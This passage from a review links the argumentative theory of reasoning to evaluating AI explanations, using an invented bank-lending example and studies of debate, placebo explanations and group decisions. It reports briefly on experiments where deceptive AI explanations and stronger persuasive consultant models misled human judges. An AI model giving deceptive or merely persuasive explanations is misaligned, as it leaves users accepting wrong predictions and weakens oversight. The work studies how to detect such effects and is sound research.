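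Maralee Harrell, another commentator, doubts that people without training are skilled judges of arguments, even when they are impartial. She points to studies that Mercier and Sperber themselves cite. In one, people's view of who had to prove their case depended on who had spoken first. In another, they mistook harmless repetition for circular reasoning. Mercier's later review is more favourable, citing experiments in which people gave less weight to an argument from authority if the authority was not an expert or had a conflict of interest. Both views can be right, since people may notice some faults in an argument and miss others.

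### Objections to the evolutionary story

None of these experiments depends on why reasoning evolved. If people look mainly for reasons that support their own answers and judge other people's reasons more strictly, anyone designing a test of explanations can use that fact without accepting the theory. The evolutionary claim needs separate support and has met serious objections.

Jean-Louis Dessalles agrees that reasoning evolved for argument, but asks what the speaker gains, since natural selection doesn't favor individuals for improving what a group knows. He suggests that people argue to show others how good they are at detecting lies and errors.

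Dogramaci presses a similar point about myside bias. It would clearly benefit a speaker to make others believe whatever suits him, but myside bias only helps him spread what he already believes, which may be false or may not serve his interests. Dogramaci goes through the possible cases:

- If the speaker and the listener have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely to be the one who is wrong, so persuading the listener brings no benefit on average.
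- If the speaker knows that he has better evidence, he can simply share it.
- If he doesn't know whose evidence is better, he will push his view just as hard when his evidence is worse.

After reading a draft, Mercier replied that it is best for both people to start by assuming they are right and let listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci answers that people who give way more easily in a disagreement might find the truth just as efficiently.

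The 2017 book also has an argument based on the division of labour. Two engineers must choose between a suspension bridge and a cantilever bridge. If each prefers a different design, each can look for the advantages of one and the drawbacks of the other, so together they cover both sides and each does half the work. Dogramaci accepts that this might save time on a bridge, but he thinks the reasons for and against most everyday choices are easy to find. He doesn't mention that the division works only if the engineers disagree. If both prefer the suspension bridge, nobody will look for the reasons against it. An ability designed to divide labour ought to make people look for opposing reasons when no one else is doing so, but groups that already agree tend to look for more reasons to support their view.

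Another difficulty for the theory is explaining why evolution would have left people so poor at reasoning alone. Dogramaci argues that early humans must often have faced situations where unbiased solitary thought would have helped, and that nobody can show otherwise. People may also reason better alone than the theory suggests. Wim De Neys notes that they take longer over problems in which the intuitive answer conflicts with logic, even when they answer wrongly, so they seem to sense that something is wrong. Santibáñez Yáñez cites psychologist Keith Stanovich's work on people's ability to override their first reaction, and objects that the theory doesn't clearly account for this ability. Mercier and Sperber accept that some people learn to question their own views, but they regard this skill as going against a natural tendency.

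There is little evidence that could decide between these accounts. Arguments don't show up in the fossil record, so Mercier and Sperber rely on present-day experiments. They say their theory would be false if reasoning turned out to be better suited to some other purpose. That is a reasonable standard, but they admit that other theories lead to most of the same predictions. Many of the experiments are also older than the theory, so they support it less strongly than results predicted in advance would.

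Two rival accounts fit the asymmetry almost as well. Jonathan Evans suggests that reasoning may have evolved for argument and later taken on a second role in planning and decision-making. His example is that politicians have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the consequences. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran describe a view, based on Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work, in which private reasoning is a conversation people learn to hold with themselves. The purpose of this reasoning is to reach conclusions, but it keeps the form of a debate.

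On the second view, practice in debating should make people better at reasoning alone, and Deanna Kuhn's research with schoolchildren suggests that it does. The children debated each other in writing over many months. At first they mostly stated their own views, but later they learned to look for weaknesses in their opponents' claims. When they then wrote essays alone on a new topic, their essays were better than those of a comparison group at the same school and more often discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both sides.

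## Designing evaluations around how people judge arguments

Mercier and Sperber's evidence concerns people arguing with each other. Applying it to a bank's model means assuming that a loan officer treats an explanation as an argument she can accept or reject. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives good grounds for this assumption. He surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and concluded that explanation is a social act, in which one person passes knowledge to another and fits it to what the other already believes.

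### Explanations as arguments

According to research by Antaki and Leudar, cited by Miller, most statements people make while explaining something support a claim. Their example, "The water is hot because the central heating is on," is an explanation if the listener already knows the water is hot and an argument if the listener doubts it. A bank's explanation can be both. "She made two late payments" explains the model's refusal of Dana, which the officer can see on the screen. It is also an argument that Dana would default, which the officer may doubt. Prediction tests evaluate the sentence as an explanation of the output, while decision tests evaluate it as an argument about Dana.

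People usually argue to persuade, and Miller accepts persuasion as a possible aim of explanation. He writes that if the purpose is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better than the true cause, provided that it leads the user to act in some positive way. But nobody knows in advance which predictions are right, so a convincing style will also lead users to accept wrong ones. Miller expects sceptical users to suspect that explanations are biased, since they know that explanations are partly meant to gain their trust.

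Few researchers besides Pruthi and colleagues have connected the argumentative theory itself with explanations of AI predictions. *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) briefly cites Mercier and Sperber for the view that human explanations are argumentative. Its method can justify an investment choice through a dispute between an imaginary proponent and opponent, which the user watches without taking part. Berman's 2024 workshop paper, *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration*, cites the theory for the role of argument in joint decisions and treats each prediction as a claim that the user may challenge.

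None of them turns the difference between one-sided speakers and strict listeners into rules for experiments. Five design choices seem to follow from the theory and its evidence, but only one of them has direct support in proposals about AI:

| Design choice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Do not score explanations by approval | Inference from the theory |
| Include wrong predictions and placebo explanations | Inference from the theory; Lukassen and colleagues used both for other reasons |
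| Record the user's own answer first | Inference from the theory |
| Offer opposing arguments, or let the user question the explainer | Miller and Berman propose versions of this |
| Test groups as well as individuals | Inference from experiments on discussion |

### How accuracy can hide the harm of persuasion

Suppose a bank shows its officers a model's predictions in one of three forms. The table below gives invented acceptance rates for each form, and its last three columns give the officers' accuracy if the model is right for 80%, 60% or 95% of applicants and the acceptance rates stay the same.

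| Officers see | Accept right predictions | Accept wrong predictions | Discrimination | Model 80% right | Model 60% right | Model 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.800 | 0.650 | 0.913 |
| Arguments on both sides | 88% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.824 | 0.768 | 0.866 |

With the 80% model, the persuasive explanation doesn't change the officers' overall accuracy, because out of 1,000 predictions it leads them to accept 40 more of the right ones and 40 more of the wrong ones. But it halves discrimination, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions. The explanation would lower the officers' accuracy if the bank moved into a region where the model was right only 60% of the time.

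Discrimination can't be the only score either. When the model is right 95% of the time, arguments on both sides give the highest discrimination but the lowest accuracy, because there are few mistakes to catch and officers reject some correct advice. At these acceptance rates, two-sided arguments lead to higher accuracy than the prediction alone only if the model is right less than about 91% of the time.

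### Approval as a score

If people accept an argument partly because it is short or agrees with what they already think, their approval is weak evidence that it helps them. Miller's survey describes experiments by Lombrozo in which people chose between explanations of a patient's symptoms. They preferred a single disease to a combination, even when given figures showing that the combination was more likely. The combination had to be much more likely before most people chose it.

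People also overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it, an effect that Byrne's *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes as the illusion of explanatory depth. An evaluator who wants ratings of understanding should therefore collect them after users have tried to explain the model's decision in their own words.

A small medical study shows how much the wording of a rating question matters. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) asked eight physicians to consider ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting and a psychogenic seizure. A program turned the output of standard explanation methods into three kinds of argument: two findings that supported the diagnosis,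 two findings that ruled out each alternative, or changes that would have led to a different diagnosis.

The physicians rated the arguments as moderately comprehensible or better, and they preferred the plain supporting findings. But most of them gave low scores to the statement that they would use a similar explanation with a colleague. That is a harder test, because a colleague may object. In interviews, the physicians said they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were, and that every case came with the same kinds of argument.

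High plausibility ratings also partly reflect a filter on the features. If the features that mattered most to the model weren't on the experts' list of relevant signs, Liedeker and colleagues replaced them with less important features that were. This makes an argument more plausible but less faithful to the model. The study also can't show whether the arguments improve diagnosis, because the physicians gave no second diagnosis after reading them and almost all their first diagnoses were correct.

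Persuasion is no better a score than approval, and giving reasons doesn't always increase it. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses a mathematical model of an expert who disagrees with an AI. Either the AI has noticed something the expert missed, or both have seen the same facts and weigh them differently. Suppose a loan officer who learns the AI's reasons would give it a 90% chance of being right in the first situation and 40% in the second, and so would follow it only in the first. If the AI hides its reasons and she thinks both situations equally likely, she gives it a 65% chance and follows it every time.

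Hiding the reasons doubles how often she accepts the advice, from half of the disagreements to all of them, and lowers her accuracy in those cases from 0.75 (the average of 0.90 and 0.60) to 0.65. Li and colleagues show that hiding reasons can instead raise accuracy when experts would otherwise reject good advice to look competent, because it makes deferring less embarrassing. Their result is theoretical, not experimental, but it gives evaluators a reason to measure acceptance and accuracy separately.

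### Wrong predictions and placebo explanations

Someone who looks only for supporting arguments can usually find some even for a false conclusion. The same is true of a language model that has to justify a bank's prediction, so if evaluators tested it only on correct predictions, all of its persuasiveness would look like a benefit.

The clearest evidence comes from *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), a preregistered online experiment in which 1,192 people made 20 judgements each. An AI system helped them assess information such as news headlines, sometimes honestly and sometimes deceptively. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than either deceptive verdicts without explanations or honest explanations. If ordinary mistakes had the same effect, explanations would raise the acceptance of wrong predictions more than that of right ones, as in the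 invented case. But a lending model doesn't make mistakes in order to mislead, so the experiment is better evidence that explanations can have this effect than that they usually will.

A set of 20 typical cases from the bank would include only four wrong predictions. Showing ten right and ten wrong ones, measuring the acceptance rate for each group, and calculating accuracy for the model's true error rate is more efficient. But officers who learn the outcomes will notice how often the model fails and become more suspicious than they would be at work. The bank can avoid this by withholding the outcomes until the end, though officers then can't learn from them.

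A placebo explanation tests whether the content of an argument matters. The officer could read an argument written for a different applicant, with the same length, tone and conclusion. If she accepts the prediction as often as she does with the real argument, the presence of an argument probably persuaded her, rather than its quality. A finer test would compare strong and weak arguments for the same prediction, as Petty and Cacioppo did with their students. Careful listeners should accept more predictions after the strong arguments.

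But a placebo full of irrelevant details could weaken an officer's confidence in the prediction and make the real explanation look good by comparison, so the experiment also needs a group that sees only the prediction. In experiments by Tetlock and Boettger that Miller describes, people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Irrelevant facts about him made their predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later experiment when people learned that the researchers had chosen the facts at random.

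### The user's own answer

If people mostly look for reasons to keep the answer they already have, an evaluator needs to know what that answer was. Suppose officers who see only the prediction accept 60 of 100 wrong predictions, but in 45 of those cases the officer had already chosen the same wrong answer. The prediction misled officers in only the other 15 cases. If adding a persuasive explanation raises the total to 80 and the 45 stay the same, officers are misled in 35 cases. Acceptances rise by a third, but the number of cases in which officers are misled more than doubles.

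The theory also suggests that an officer who has already written down an answer may use the explanation's weak points to defend it. In the apartment-price experiments, one difference between the ways of presenting the model disappeared when people first wrote down their own estimates. Results from officers who answer first may therefore not apply to a bank where officers see the prediction from the start.

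Randomly assigning half of the officers to answer first would show how large the effect is. The other half would provide the estimate of how the explanation works in normal use. Liedeker and colleagues recorded each physician's diagnosis, confidence and reasons before showing any arguments, mainly to check whether the experts agreed. Repeating their study and also collecting a final diagnosis could show how many physicians changed their minds, and in which direction.

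### Arguments on both sides

Mercier expects better results when opinions conflict, because people then spend more effort evaluating arguments than producing them. Researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems have tested a similar idea by comparing consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer, with debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers and a judge decides.

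*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two by having people judge claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited some people who agreed with the scientific consensus and some who were sceptical of it.

| Judges | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after | Debate, before | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |

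Debate raised judges' scores by about 8 percentage points relative to one-sided advice, which is a substantial effect. The study reports 10 points because it compares only the final scores, and the debate group started nearly two points ahead. Sceptical judges gained as much from debate as the others, rising from 62.0% to 69.0%. One-sided advice seems to have affected sceptical and mainstream judges differently. Mainstream judges lost 7.5 points but the average fell by only 1.4, so the sceptics must have improved, by about 5 points if the groups were the same size.

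In the usual form of consultancy, the consultant argues for the right answer half of the time. If judges start agreeing with the consultant more often, by the same amount whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy stays the same. A fall in accuracy therefore means that they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which stronger language models, acting as consultants, won more agreement from judges and made them less accurate.

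Arguments for both answers don't always help readers, and they didn't in a 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues. When they do help, the benefit may come from seeing both cases or from watching each side answer the other. *Confirmation bias* describes a control condition called double consultancy, which can separate these effects by giving the judge an argument for each side without an exchange between them. Researchers who used it found it the strongest of the alternatives they compared with debate. A bank should include this condition too, since two short arguments are cheaper to produce and quicker to read than a debate.

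Language models may be poor substitutes for people in these experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used both as judges, and its title gives the main contrast. The study's figures for AI judges show why averages are not enough:

| AI judges' starting position | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after | Debate, before | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
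| Mostly right | 92% | 75% | 91% | 93% |
| Mostly wrong | 11% | 21% | 13% | 8% |

One-sided advice moved both groups of AI judges towards the middle, but debate slightly strengthened each group's initial view. In the COVID-19 study, however, people on both sides became more accurate after a debate. An evaluator who had tested debate only on AI judges would have missed its benefit to people.

### Evidence for the user's own hypotheses

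Miller has since proposed a more radical change, called evaluative AI, in which the system makes no recommendation. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a system recommends an answer and then defends it, users may fix on the answer or dismiss it without much thought. Evaluative AI instead presents several hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, and leaves the user to weigh them. A loan officer who suspected that Dana would default could see the evidence for and against that suspicion.

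One existing version measures each piece of evidence by its weight of evidence, which shows both the direction and the strength of its effect. In the usual formula, for evidence e and hypothesis h:

weight of evidence = log [P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false)]

In the earlier loan example, half of the applicants had regular deposits and repaid with probability 0.9, while the other half repaid with probability 0.3. Therefore, 75% of applicants who repay have regular deposits, compared with 12.5% of those who default. The ratio of these percentages is 6, and its natural logarithm is about 1.8, so regular deposits are strong evidence for repayment. For an applicant without them, the ratio is 0.25/0.875, or about 0.29, with a logarithm of about −1.25. The officer updates her starting estimate by multiplying the odds of repayment by the ratio. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, before she sees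 the statements, and 1.5 × 6 = 9 after she sees regular deposits, which is the 90% chance in the example.

Yin and colleagues want to extend this with a network of arguments. Each hypothesis and piece of evidence has a starting weight between 0 and 1, and links show which ones support or attack others. A fixed calculation adjusts each weight based on the strength of whatever supports or attacks it, then ranks the hypotheses. In their medical example, symptoms support or attack possible diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics both end with a strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator ends with 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change the ranking by changing a weight or adding an argument.

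Yin and colleagues also list properties of a good ranking. For example, new evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and small changes in the weights should not overturn the whole order. Several existing calculations satisfy the first property, but they don't know whether any satisfies the second. These properties concern the calculation, and their position paper reports no test with users. Such a test is important because a ranking could bring back the problem Miller wanted to remove. A busy doctor may read the top line as a recommendation, although Yin and colleagues say it is not a final decision.

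Evaluators would also need to score users differently, because an officer who sees no recommendation has nothing to accept or reject. They could still run the bank's model without showing her its output, and record how often her decision matches the model's when the model is right and when it is wrong. This would allow a fair comparison with officers who see the model's recommendation.

### Questioning the explainer

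The user can also supply the opposition. Berman built a game in which players use a person's musical tastes to guess whether they are introverted. An assistant offers a guess, and the player can ask why. The assistant might answer that the person likes high-energy music. If the player doesn't see the connection, it adds that people who like such music are more likely to be introverted. Following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, Berman calls the first answer data and the second a warrant, the general rule that connects the data with the claim.

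Popular explanation methods supply at most the data. LIME may show that a preference of 0.34 for danceable music was important, but it doesn't identify the warrant, the general pattern the model has learned. Berman's assistant can state its warrants accurately because it uses a simple additive model, in which each feature always pushes the output in the same direction.

Berman suggests that warrants could improve decisions in two ways. A user may doubt the general rule, or may know that it doesn't apply to the case at hand. But Berman says he knows of no data showing that this kind of argument helps people who work with AI.

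*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI agents with a similar purpose. If a doctor adds that a patient can't tolerate a drug, for instance, the agent should recalculate and perhaps withdraw its recommendation. The paper lists questions that evaluations should answer, including whether checking the arguments takes longer than working alone, whether joint decisions contain fewer errors, and how easily people can find and correct mistakes.

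To test the last question, a researcher could insert one false premise into half of the arguments, such as a late payment that Dana never made, and let officers question the system. The score should include how often they find the false premise and how often they wrongly reject a true one, because an officer who disputes everything would find every fault. The researcher should also record which officers ask any questions. The theory suggests that officers will mostly challenge predictions they disagree with, which would leave mistakes they share with the system unexamined.

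### Groups as well as individuals

Group discussion may correct such mistakes if the members start with different views. Many banks and hospitals already make difficult decisions in committees, so testing explanations on people one at a time may not match how people will use them.

The right comparison for a discussion is a vote without one. If each of three officers accepts a prediction with probability q, independently of the others, a majority accepts it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). For the invented acceptance rates and the 80% model, this gives:

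| Officers see | One officer's accuracy | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.800 | 0.848 |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.800 | 0.815 |
| Arguments on both sides | 0.824 | 0.898 |

Voting makes the harm of persuasion visible, because a majority would accept 65% of the wrong predictions without an explanation and 90% with the persuasive one. In practice, the gains from voting would be smaller, because officers who read the same text tend to make the same mistakes. Discussion should count as helpful only if it leads to better decisions than voting does.

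In the 2026 debate study, group deliberation helped panels of AI judges when their members were diverse. But diverse panels of three were already more accurate before they heard the debate (60% versus 51%), so an evaluator has to measure the improvement as well as the final score.

Experiments with groups also need more participants. Group members influence each other, so their answers are not independent, and the study's statistical tests therefore treat each group of human judges as a cluster. If the final answers within groups of five have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is the number of people divided by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. An experiment with 300 people would then be about as precise as one with 100 people working alone.

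### When good judges are poor predictors

These designs measure how well people judge a case with the help of arguments, and their results can conflict with those of prediction tests. Suppose a loan officer reads that an applicant has made two late payments, then reads the opposing argument that both fell in a month when he was in hospital. She lends to him, and he repays. She has judged the arguments well, but the second one may lead her to expect the bank's model to allow for illness. The model doesn't include illness, so she would predict its next decision less accurately than before.

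A colleague who has memorised the formula can predict every output of the model and still accept every mistake it makes. The two-sided arguments could therefore have a negative simulation gain and a positive behavioural value, while the formula scored perfectly on the prediction test and had no value for lending. Evaluations for the officer's job should rely on the decision test. The prediction test suits an auditor better, because an auditor has to find out what the model does.

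Miller's survey is compatible with both. It describes the philosopher Douglas Walton's proposal that an explanation should end with an examination, in which the listener answers new questions to show real understanding. Asking an officer what the model would do with another applicant is one such examination. It should come after her decision on the case, so that it doesn't change how she reads the arguments.

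Warrants can help with both tasks. "Each late payment lowers the score by 5" gives an officer a rule that she can dispute or apply to the next applicant. A warrant that gives only a direction, as in Berman's game, is less useful for prediction. Someone who knows that energetic music counts towards introversion and danceable music counts against it still can't tell what the model will conclude about a person who likes both.

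The idea that people commit themselves to the reasons they give also links the two tests. A model has no reputation to lose, so somebody has to check that its decisions fit the stated reasons. The bank could run the model on applicants for whom the stated reason implies a particular decision, and show the officer how often the model made that decision. If it did so in only 120 of 200 cases, she would know not to rely on the reason as an account of the model. The physicians said something close to this was missing when they explained why they would not repeat the program's arguments to a colleague.
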